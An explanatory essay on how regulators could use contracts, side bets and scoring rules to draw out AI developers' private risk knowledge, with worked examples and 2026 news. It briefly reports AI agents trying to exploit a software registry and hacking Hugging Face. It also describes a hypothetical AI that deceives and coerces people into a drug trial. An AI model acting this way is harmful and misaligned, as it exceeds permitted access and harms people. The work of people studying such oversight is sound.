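# Eliciting an AI developer's private risk information through contracts

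## What AI developers know about risk that a regulator does not

A company that builds an advanced AI model usually knows more about the model's dangers than the government agency that oversees it. Its engineers trained the model, ran the safety tests and watched colleagues use it before anyone outside could. The agency relies mostly on what the company gives it. Economists call this kind of knowledge private information, and they call the study of rules that bring it out mechanism design. The usual tool is a contract in a broad sense. A regulator offers a set of terms, such as licences, fees, refunds and penalties, and the developer's choice among them reveals part of what it knows. Economists developed most of the theory for auctions, insurance and public utilities. Its use for AI is recent and still mostly theoretical.

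### The gap in 2026

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a risk report that described an internal model called "Model 2". Staff used the model heavily for tasks including coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. When no customer can use a model, the company holds nearly all the evidence about it.

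Three months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. The story relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how widely staff share the worry. A regulator would want to know about such doubts among the people closest to a model, and these became public through the press.

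A regulator may also not learn of an incident, because the developer that holds the information initially decides whether it is worth reporting. In September 2026, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had targeted a software registry called RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report with the European Union's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI had reported a more serious incident, in which its agents hacked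 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Euractiv infers that the company may read the duty narrowly.

A developer has reasons to understate the risks of its models. In September, OpenAI initially limited its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers after the model reached the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A frank finding of danger can reduce sales just before such an offering. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to "game" the benchmarks that regulation relies on. This does not prove that either company misreported a risk, but a regulator cannot simply assume that their reports are accurate.

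The developer does not know everything either, so even its honest risk estimate can rest on a false premise. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but its August report disclosed that these had not run on part of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal website ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk rating once it did.

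### What developers must disclose, and why it is hard to check

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), but three states have acted. The most developed regime is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers every developer of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds.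 Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

New York's law has a shorter deadline of 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December the Commission was still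 assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, and that whether the Act covers incidents during testing is disputed because it exempts research.

A regulator can often get a developer's risk estimate, but checking it is harder, partly because the estimate is a probability. Suppose a developer reports the yearly chance of a catastrophe as 1 in 1,000 when its own tests suggest 1 in 50. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9% on the reported figure and 98% on the one from its tests, so the regulator learns almost nothing from such a year about which figure was right.

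California's statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer is therefore not penalized for sincere optimism within the range of reasonable opinion. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in the statute's large-developer class.

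Much of the evidence is also confidential. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview because they could help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, needed unpublished material to check a single section of another Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily gave non-public information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

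Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its Attorney General. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a sensible first step that generates evidence, but also calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. Better audits would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the regulator would still have to get whatever they missed from the developer, who needs a reason to tell the truth.

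### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and applies for a licence. The developer knows from its tests whether the model is "risky" or "safe" (meaning that the danger is small, not zero), but the regulator cannot see the results. A developer's *type* is what it privately knows when the regulator asks, so this developer has two possible types. The regulator issues two licences: a light track with few safeguards and a strict track with heavy ones, such as vetted customers and constant monitoring. The developer's profit before it pays the regulator anything is as follows.

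| | Light track | Strict track |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model | 120 | 40 |
| Safe model | 80 | −20 |

The risky model earns more than the safe one on either track because the abilities that make it dangerous also make it useful. Under the strict track's heavy safeguards, the developer can still sell the risky model to a few vetted buyers, but the safe model loses the mass market it depends on. The regulator wants the risky model on the strict track because the harm it expects from that model on the light track outweighs the 80 that the developer gives up. It wants the safe model on the light track, where the model can earn a profit and does little damage.

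A regulator that could see the type would have an easy job. It would charge a safe developer 80 for the light track and a risky one 40 for the strict track, and neither would have anything left over. Since it cannot, it has to post a menu of tracks and fees and let the developer choose. Two conditions decide whether the menu works:

- The *participation constraint*: each type does at least as well by accepting the contract as by walking away. Walking away here means not releasing the model, for a profit of zero.
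- *Incentive compatibility*: each type does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by any false report. Here a false report is a choice of the track intended for the other type.

Developers pay a flat fee, L on the light track or S on the strict track, that does not depend on later events. A safe developer accepts only if 80 − L is at least zero, so L can be at most 80. A risky developer chooses the strict track only if 40 − S is at least 120 − L, so the light track must cost at least 80 more than the strict one. Since L is at most 80, S can be at most zero. The separating menu that raises the most money therefore charges 80 for the light track and nothing for the strict track.

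The other conditions hold as well. A safe developer ends with zero on its own track and would lose 20 on the strict one, so it has no reason to switch. A risky developer ends with 40 on the strict track and would also end with 40 if it passed its model off as safe (120 − 80). Economists usually assume that a developer with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth. A regulator that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can pay the risky developer a small extra sum to take the strict track.

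The 40 is an *information rent*, the profit a party keeps only because others do not know what it knows. The regulator cannot reduce it by adjusting the fees. If the regulator charges 10 for the strict track, the risky developer keeps 30 on that track but 40 on the light track, so it misreports. If the regulator raises the light fee to 90 to prevent this, the safe developer drops out.

Separation by flat fees also depends on the move from the light track to the strict one costing a safe developer more than a risky one. Here the move costs them 100 and 80, so if the light track's fee is higher by between 80 and 100, the risky developer chooses the strict track and the safe developer chooses the light one. If the safe model earned 20 on the strict track instead of losing 20, the move would cost its developer only 60. The fee difference would then have to be at least 80 to get the risky developer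 onto the strict track and at most 60 to keep the safe developer on the light one, so no menu of flat fees could separate them.

Two further assumptions become important later. *Risk neutrality* means that a party cares only about its average payoff, so it is indifferent between a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Flat fees involve no gamble, so this assumption matters only once payments depend on chance. A *common prior* means that the parties' beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. Before the tests, the developer and regulator would have put the same probability on the model being risky, and they agree on what each test result would imply.

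That is a strong assumption for AI, where experts with access to much the same evidence disagree sharply. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the developer is more optimistic than society, bears only part of the harm and holds beliefs that the regulator cannot observe. Taxes on expected or actual harm then generally fail to produce the right amount of testing and release. The paper instead proposes two-stage approval, with a trial on a limited group of users wherever the regulator is not ready to permit full release.

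### Why the timing and the rent matter

The regulator wants the developer's information before release, while it can still choose the safeguards. If it puts every model on the light track and waits for an accident to expose the risky ones, the strict track comes too late for the people harmed, and a fine may punish the developer but can't undo the harm.

The menu of 80 and 0 already puts each model on the right track, which is enough for a regulator that does not mind who keeps the money. But the rent goes only to developers with risky models. A company deciding what to build would see a profit of 40 after fees from a risky model and nothing from a safe one, an incentive that a safety regulator should avoid creating. The lost fees could also have paid for inspections.

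The rent also gives the regulator an incentive to choose a worse policy. It could offer only the strict track, at a fee of 40. Risky developers would pay the fee and keep no rent, while safe developers would stay out of the market. Let p be the probability that a model is risky. The separating menu brings in 80 × (1 − p) on average, and the strict-only policy brings in 40 × p. If p exceeds two thirds, the strict-only policy brings in more, so a regulator that counted only its revenue would keep safe models off the market in order to charge risky developers the full 40. Economists have a possible solution called a side bet, which attaches to a report a payment whose size and sign depend on a later outcome.

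### Trout's request

In 2024 Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, publicly asked people trained in mechanism design to help find a reliable way to get frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, to put effort into estimating their risk and to report the estimates honestly. The estimates would set prices in an insurance scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for a class of catastrophic harms and near misses, and would have to buy private insurance for losses that the market can carry, up to about $500 billion. For losses above that, the government would charge each developer a premium in proportion to its risk. Trout described the premium as a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes a company pay for the harm its activity imposes on others. Developers would pay it in advance, because a company bankrupted by a disaster cannot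 pay afterwards.

Everything then depends on the risk estimates. Trout thought that a government agency should try to make its own, through audits and forecasts, but expected this to be expensive and to leave much of the gap between its knowledge and the developers' in place. A mechanism that rewarded honest reports should cost less and use more of what the developers know. It would also let a company report what its secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets, such as its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

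As in the running example, the obstacle is that every developer reports the lowest risk it can defend if the premium rises with the reported risk and nothing else depends on the report. Trout's word "effortful" adds a requirement missing from the example, where the developer already knows its type. A real laboratory has to investigate to learn its risk, as Anthropic's eleven months of missing filters suggest. Trout's best guess at a solution was a survey scheme that scores each answer against the answers of others. Trout estimated that finding a suitable mechanism might take a collaborator only about 40 hours if one already existed, but doubted that one did.

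## How payments tied to a later outcome draw the information out

Almost forty years earlier, economists had described a mechanism close to the one Trout wanted, although it takes the developer's knowledge as given and does not pay for the effort of acquiring it. Developers with safe and risky models earn different profits, but they also expect different outcomes once people use the model. The mechanism relies on this second difference, which flat fees ignore. If the regulator can later see what happened, it can offer a bet on the outcome that costs an honest developer nothing on average and a dishonest one a great deal.

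### A side bet in the running example

Suppose that each developer picks a licence and then releases its model to a small group of users. Every model goes through this limited release, whichever licence was picked, and the developer and the regulator both see whether an incident occurs. The chance of an incident is 0.1 for a safe model and 0.4 for a risky one, and the developer cannot influence it after picking the licence. The disasters that worry regulators most are far rarer, which makes the payments needed much larger.

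The regulator still charges 80 for the light track but now adds a side bet. The developer pays a fine of 120 if an incident occurs and receives a reward of 13.33 if none does.

| | Safe model | Risky model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected fine | 12 | 48 |
| Expected reward | 12 | 8 |
| Expected result of the bet | 0 | −40 |

Under flat fees, a risky developer could keep 40 by passing its model off as safe. The bet removes that gain. Since lying now leaves a risky developer with nothing, the regulator can raise the strict track's fee from zero to 40, which leaves a risky developer that tells the truth with nothing as well (40 − 40). A safe developer ends with zero on the light track and would lose 60 on the strict one. Each model is on the right track and neither type keeps an information rent, a result economists call *full surplus extraction*.

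A risky developer is indifferent here between lying and telling the truth. If the regulator raises the fine to 150 and the reward to 16.67, a safe developer still breaks even on average, but a risky developer that lies now expects to lose 10.

Risky models are therefore no longer more profitable to build than safe ones. The regulator collects 80 × (1 − p) + 40 × p on average, where p is the probability that a model is risky. This is more than it would collect under either flat-fee policy, so the regulator has no financial reason to keep safe models off the market.

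The bet also works where no flat fees could separate the developers. In the variant where the safe model earns 20 on the strict track, its developer would still lose 20 by paying 40 for that track, so each developer chooses the track meant for its model under the same fees and bet.

All of this holds when judged before anyone knows the outcome, which economists call *interim*. After the outcome (*ex post*), one in ten safe developers has paid 120 on top of its fee despite reporting honestly, which matters if companies fear large losses or cannot pay them.

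The amounts come from two equations. Let pS and pR be the chances of an incident for a safe and a risky model, F the fine, R the reward, and G what a risky developer would gain by lying if there were no bet (40 in the example). The bet has to be worth zero to a safe developer and has to cost a risky one G:

pS × F = (1 − pS) × R

pR × F − (1 − pR) × R = G

The upper equation gives R = pS × F / (1 − pS). Putting this into the lower one gives F × (pR − pS) / (1 − pS) = G, and therefore:

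**F = G(1 − pS) / (pR − pS)**

**R = G pS / (pR − pS)**

The fine and the reward add up to G / (pR − pS), so the stakes grow as the two beliefs get closer. If a risky model had an incident with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, the fine would be 360 and the reward 40. If the probability were 0.11, the fine would be 3,600 and the reward 400. A risk-neutral safe developer would accept even the larger bet, because it would still lose nothing on average.

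The regulator could instead wait for the limited release and judge the model by the result, but a single trial is weak evidence. If the regulator initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or risky, an incident would raise the probability of "risky" to 80%, and a trial without one would lower it only to 40%. With the side bet, the regulator gets a definite answer before the trial begins, because the developer supplies the knowledge and the trial only has to make lying expensive. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) compares these two uses of data in general and finds that some kinds of noise make data worse for estimating a quantity without weakening the incentives for honesty that can be based on it.

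### The theorem and its proof

The idea comes from auctions. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take the whole surplus from buyers whose valuations may depend on one another's characteristics. Their *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) establishes exactly when the seller of a single object can earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay.

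In these auctions, one bidder's bet pays out according to another bidder's report. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives a version with two people, each of whom has a high or a low valuation and thinks the other has the same one with probability 2/3. Suppose the designer offers a bet that pays λ if the other person reports a low valuation and costs 2λ if the other person reports a high one. A person with a low valuation expects to break even, while a person with a high valuation expects to lose λ, which the designer can make as large as it likes. The formula above gives the same amounts for probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

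The general argument applies whatever the source of the outcome. It assumes a finite number of developer types and possible outcomes. Everyone observes one of these outcomes after the developer has chosen a contract. Each type t has a *belief vector* π(t), which lists the probability it assigns to each outcome. In the example, the vectors are (0.9, 0.1) for a safe developer and (0.6, 0.4) for a risky one, with the probability of "no incident" listed first. A contract c lists one payment for each outcome. Its expected cost to type t is π(t)·c, the sum of those payments weighted by t's probabilities. Everyone is risk-neutral, and the regulator knows every type's belief vector but not the developer's type.

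Let v(t) be the profit of type t before it pays anything. A menu with one contract c(t) for each type extracts the full surplus if each type t expects to pay exactly v(t) under its own contract and at least v(t) under every other type's. Cremer and McLean's condition for full extraction is *convex independence*, which means that no type's belief vector is a weighted average of the other types' belief vectors. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives a form of the proof that builds the contracts one type at a time.

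1. Take a type t and collect all the weighted averages of the other types' belief vectors. They form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. By convex independence, π(t) lies outside it.
2. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) fits between such a set and a point outside it. Read as money, the boundary is a list of payments, one for each outcome, whose expected cost is strictly higher for every other type than for t.
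3. Subtract t's expected cost from every payment on the list. Each type's probabilities add up to one, so this lowers everyone's expected cost by the same amount. The new list z(t) costs type t nothing on average, and π(s)·z(t) is positive for every other type s.
4. Set the contract to c(t) = v(t) + α z(t), where α is a positive number. Type t expects to pay v(t) whatever α is. Another type s expects to pay v(t) + α π(s)·z(t), so it cannot gain from this contract once α exceeds (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z(t)). There are finitely many other types, so some α is large enough for all of them.

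Doing this for every type completes the menu. If each contract also has its own licence, as in the running example, v(s) − v(t) in the last step becomes the amount type s would gain by claiming t's licence at a fee of v(t).

The construction produces less obvious bets when there are three types. For instance, the example could include a "middling" model, and the regulator could distinguish minor incidents from serious ones.

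| | No incident | Minor incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Middling model | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Risky model | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The vector halfway between the safe and risky ones is (0.75, 0.17, 0.08). The middling model has more minor incidents and fewer serious ones than this midpoint, so its vector is not an average of the other two. The steps above give a bet in which the developer pays 19 if nothing happens, receives 81 after a minor incident and pays 119 after a serious one. On average, the bet costs a middling developer nothing, a safe one 11 and a risky one 9. Multiplying all three payments by ten raises the average cost to 110 for the safe developer and 90 for the risky one.

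Now suppose that the regulator records only whether an incident occurred, and that the probability of one is 0.1 for a safe developer, 0.25 for a middling one and 0.4 for a risky one. Because 0.25 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.4, any bet's expected cost to the middling developer is the average of its expected costs to the other two. A bet that is fair to the middling developer has an expected cost of zero to it, so if the bet deters the safe developer with an expected loss, it offers the risky one an equal expected gain, and vice versa.

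Whether this prevents the regulator from extracting the full surplus depends on the profits. Suppose all three models belong on the light track, where the safe, middling and risky models earn 80, 90 and 120, and the regulator wants to charge each developer its full profit. A risky developer would gain 30 by paying the middling developer's 90, so the bet in the middling contract must cost it at least 30. The same bet is then worth at least 30 to a safe developer, which would expect to pay no more than 60 for a licence worth 80. It would keep at least 20, so no menu of contracts can take the whole surplus. If the middling model earned 110 instead, the bet would have to cost a risky developer only 10. A safe developer would then expect to pay 100 for the middling contract and would not choose it, so full extraction is possible. Convex independence guarantees full extraction whatever the profits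 are.

If there are at least as many outcomes as types, almost every assignment of beliefs to types satisfies the condition. Three points in a plane, for example, fall on one line only by coincidence, and a small change in any of them means they no longer line up. Economists therefore often describe full extraction as the normal case once beliefs differ at all.

Testing creates a systematic exception to convex independence. Under a common prior, a developer that has not yet run its safety tests assigns each outcome the average of the probabilities it would assign after a good result and after a bad one, weighted by how likely each result is. Its belief vector is therefore a weighted average of the safe and risky vectors, however finely the regulator classifies incidents. As Azrieli and colleagues point out, convex independence in effect rules out experts who differ in how certain they are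 about the same quantity. The theorem fits a regulator that knows how thoroughly each developer has tested its model, but it fits less well when the regulator cannot tell applicants that have tested thoroughly from those that have barely started.

### Why honesty alone is not enough

The side bet is related to an older kind of payment, the *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for stating the probability it really believes. A common version pays 1 − (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p expects to receive:

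1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p. The forecaster therefore does best by being honest.

Azrieli and colleagues apply this rule to a drug company that has privately studied how many patients its drug helps. The regulator can test the drug on only one patient. That test is almost useless for checking the company's figure, but if payments depend on its result, the company does best by reporting its estimate honestly. The regulator can draw out only the company's average estimate of the share of patients the drug helps this way. Testing a second patient would let it also draw out the variance, a measure of how unsure the company is.

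To extract the surplus, the regulator must control how much each honest type expects to pay, and a standard scoring rule gives it little control. In the running example, the quadratic rule pays an honest safe developer 0.91 on average and an honest risky one 0.76. The regulator can multiply the score by some number k and add a flat fee. To collect 80 from the safe developer and 40 from the risky one, it would need a k of about −267. But a negative k pays developers more for wrong probabilities than for right ones. According to Azrieli and colleagues, this lack of control is why Cremer and McLean did not use a standard quadratic rule.

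The three-type example also shows that a regulator can get honest reports without being able to extract all the profit. When the regulator records only whether an incident occurred, the quadratic rule still makes 0.25 the best report for a middling developer, as long as nothing else depends on the report. But no menu extracts the full profits of 80, 90 and 120. Honest reporting only requires different types to hold different beliefs, while full extraction for any pattern of profits also requires that no type's belief be a weighted average of the others'.

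### Public signals and a continuum of types

A regulator facing a single developer cannot tie payments to a rival bidder's report. The closest classical treatment of its problem is Riordan and Sappington's *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988). In their model, a buyer orders from a risk-neutral seller who alone knows its costs, and a public signal correlated with those costs appears later. They found two situations in which the buyer does as well as if it had known the costs from the start.

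In one of them, the signal is at least as rich as the seller's private information. In the finite case, this means there are at least as many possible signals as cost levels. The other covers coarser signals and requires one particular signal to become more likely as costs rise. That signal's probability must also be more concave in the seller's cost type than the cost function is, meaning that the probability levels off more. The middling model that earned 110 illustrates the same logic. A bet on a single yes-or-no event was enough because the model's profit was above the average of its neighbours' profits. A regulator that knows roughly how profits vary with risk may therefore not need a detailed classification of incidents.

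Real risk varies by degree, and McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, allowed a continuum of types and a wide range of settings beyond auctions. Their condition extends convex independence by requiring that no type's belief be an average of other types' beliefs, even infinitely many of them. They proved that a designer can offer a menu that leaves every type with arbitrarily little rent if and only if this condition holds. They concluded that information rents, and the inefficient policies designers adopt to reduce them, are an artifact of assuming that each party's information is independent of everyone else's.

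With a continuum of types, the designer can make the rent as small as it likes, but not necessarily zero. In the finite proof, α had to exceed the ratio of another type's gain from lying to the bet's cost to that type. In a continuum, some types are almost identical to t, so their gain and cost are both close to zero, and the ratio may grow without limit. The designer therefore tolerates a small rent, say 1, and ignores types so close to t that they would gain less than that by taking t's contract. All other types are at least some minimum distance from t, so a single α deters them. The menu can even be finite, with similar types sharing a contract.

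Lopomo and colleagues settled the open question of whether some menu can always remove the last bit of rent, by giving an example where none can. Each belief vector in the example can be drawn as a point in a plane. The types run from 0 to 1, and their beliefs lie along the curved part of a letter D with rounded corners, with types 0 and 1 at the two places where the curve meets the straight side. No belief is an average of the others, so McAfee and Reny's condition holds.

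A bet that is fair to type 0 and favours no other type corresponds to a straight line that touches the D at type 0's point and has the whole D on one side. The curve joins the straight side smoothly there, so the only such line runs along the straight side. That line also passes through type 1's point, so the bet is also worth zero to type 1. If type 1 has a higher profit than type 0, it can take type 0's contract and keep the difference, however large the bet is.

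The designer can get almost everything by combining two bets. The first comes from tilting the line slightly, which makes a bet that is fair to type 0 and costly to type 1 but profitable for some types on the curve near type 0. The second is a large multiple of the original bet, which on average costs types 0 and 1 nothing and costs every other type something. With both bets in place, only types very close to type 0 still gain, and they gain very little.

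That construction works only with a finite number of outcomes. For the general case, Lopomo and colleagues use duality, a technique that searches for whatever would make a good menu impossible instead of searching for the menu itself. They look for the smallest shortfall c such that no type expects to lose more than c on its own bet or to keep more than c by taking another type's contract. The dual problem assigns weights to the types and to the pairs in which one type poses as another.

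Suppose the smallest shortfall were positive. The weights would then have to balance so exactly that changing the bets made no difference. This happens only if the belief of each type with positive weight equals the weighted average of the beliefs of the types posing as it. McAfee and Reny's condition allows that only when each type "poses" as itself, and a type gains nothing by doing so, so the smallest shortfall cannot be positive. The proof does not produce a menu, but it covers infinitely many outcomes, and the three economists suggest that the method could help with parties that are not risk-neutral.

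Exact extraction is possible again under stronger conditions. Ollár and Penta (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, obtain it for a continuum of types with a version of the "full rank" condition from the earlier finite models. A regulator should care about the size of the bets, because reducing the rent from small to very small can require a much larger α. It has little reason to care whether a developer keeps nothing or one dollar.

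### A puzzle about the model

Roger Myerson, who later won a Nobel prize for helping to found mechanism design theory, came across the result before anyone had a theorem for it. In the late 1970s, he used a computer at Northwestern University to calculate the best auction for three small examples, as Brooks and Du (2025) recount in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*. In the two examples where the buyers' values were correlated, the seller earned as much as if the buyers had no secrets. In the third, where the values were independent, the seller earned less because of the buyers' private information.

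Myerson developed his theory for the independent case, but his 1981 paper ends with a correlated example. He described its solution as a "very strange auction" with "side bets" in which the seller sometimes pays the buyers.

The economists who proved the general results were uneasy about them too. Cremer and McLean wrote in 1988 that economic intuition and informal evidence suggest their result is "counterfactual" (quoted in Ollár and Penta). McAfee and Reny thought that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". People and companies do profit from what they alone know, so a theory in which private information is almost always worthless must be leaving something out.

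The formula for the side bet works however small the difference in risk between the two developers. Suppose that a risky model has an incident with probability 0.101 and a safe one with probability 0.1. The regulator can still take the whole surplus, but to prevent a lie worth 40 it needs a fine of 36,000 if there is an incident and a reward of 4,000 if there isn't. If the two probabilities are equal, no bet can tell the developers apart and the rent of 40 returns. A difference too small to measure in practice therefore determines whether private information earns the developer 40 or nothing, which is not how any actual institution behaves.

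So economists mostly treated the theorem as evidence that one of its assumptions was wrong, and tried to find which. Cremer and McLean pointed to risk aversion, limits on liability and the common prior. Others added collusion between the parties and competition between designers. Neeman looked at the assumption that a party's beliefs reveal its profit. If two developers expect incidents equally often but one has better customers, any bet on incidents has the same expected value to both, and the one with better customers keeps a rent.

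*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) includes a second unrealistic prediction as part of the puzzle, that the designer's best contract is typically a complicated gamble. A regulator would struggle to defend in public paying a middling developer 81 after a minor incident, as in the three-type example, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Simpler contracts can be costly, though. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) studies a seller of data with one buyer, whose private information is correlated with what the seller knows. If the correlation is rich enough, the seller can take the full surplus, but this may require enormous payments in both directions. In the worst cases, simpler schemes, such as a posted price or charges that are never negative, reduce revenue by a factor proportional to the number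 of buyer types. The loss is modest with two types but may be most of the revenue with a hundred.

Most researchers responded by continuing to assume independence. Cremer and McLean had warned that this assumption "should be used only with great caution", because it gives realistic-looking results from an unrealistic premise. Brooks and Du agree that exact independence would be an extraordinary coincidence, and write that the strange auctions have confounded game theorists for forty-five years. They attribute the problem to the designer's limited knowledge rather than to correlation itself. The designer usually does not know the precise probabilities the parties assign, and a bet that fits one set of probabilities does badly with another. Auctions designed for independent values, by contrast, often work tolerably well in other settings. Brooks and Du also note that limiting the size or direction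 of payments would not eliminate the bets, because the best mechanism under such limits would still contain some.

This criticism applies most strongly to a general theory of what institutions look like. A regulator that deals with a handful of developers can write a contract for each and argue about the probabilities beforehand, so the rarity of such contracts is not by itself a reason to reject them. But the bet, in which a developer loses 120 if there is an incident and gains 13.33 if there isn't, is fair only to a developer that puts the chance of an incident at 0.1. One that honestly puts it at 0.15 would expect to lose about 7 on the light track, and would not apply.

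## Which outcomes the payments can depend on

In the running example, everyone can see whether an incident occurred during the limited release, and the developer pays at once if one did. Most real outcomes are harder to use in a contract. The regulator must be able to observe the outcome and trace it to one developer's model. The bet must come due while that developer can still pay, and the developer must not be able to change the result easily after picking a contract. Developers with safe models must also expect different results from developers with risky ones, because otherwise no bet can be used to distinguish them.

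### Candidates

The regulator cares most about catastrophes, but it could not collect a fine after human extinction. The same problem arises with much smaller disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, pointed out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once the developer was bankrupt, additional harm would not affect its finances.

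Evaluation results arrive before release and concern a single model, so they are easy to observe, attribute and base payments on. But a developer can manipulate them by tuning a model to pass a known test without removing the dangerous ability. Developers of safe and risky models then both expect to pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of manipulation among the obstacles to regulating AI. Outside audits reduce it if the auditor chooses tests that the developer has not seen. Payments can depend even on an inconclusive audit if a risky model is more likely to do badly in it. But auditors need access, and a developer whose payment depends on their findings has a new reason to withhold evidence.

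Incidents in a limited release have a similar problem, because the developer often learns of them first. In the running example, disclosing an incident costs the developer 133.33 (the fine of 120 plus the lost reward of 13.33). The regulator would need its own source of information about incidents, such as the users or the system's logs.

Near misses are harms that could easily have been much worse. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred suffer ill effects. The victims can sue and the developer can pay, but the parties will disagree about how close the system came to doing something worse.

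Designers of financial contracts must also choose which outcomes trigger payment. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, in which investors earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Waiting for a court award would make payouts accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, allows quick payment but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry avoids disputes about which company was responsible but weakens each company's incentives. Industry losses would also be a poor basis for a side bet, because a single developer's private knowledge changes their estimated probability very little. A combination described in the article would suit a side bet better. A technical failure moves money into escrow, and a court later decides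 whether to release it, so the developer gives up control of the money before it can go bankrupt.

### Rare harms and frequent proxies

Suppose the regulator ties the bet to a disaster that has probability 0.001 with a safe model and 0.004 with a risky one. The risky model is still four times as dangerous, and lying would still gain its developer 40. The reward stays at 13.33, but the fine is now 40 × 0.999 / 0.003 = 13,320. The table compares this with other outcomes the regulator might use.

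| Outcome | Chance, safe model | Chance, risky model | Fine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in the limited release | 0.1 | 0.4 | 120 | 13.33 |
| Rare disaster | 0.001 | 0.004 | 13,320 | 13.33 |
| Near miss, 50 times as common as the disaster | 0.05 | 0.2 | 253.33 | 13.33 |
| Everyday fault, slightly more common in risky models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 933.33 | 400 |
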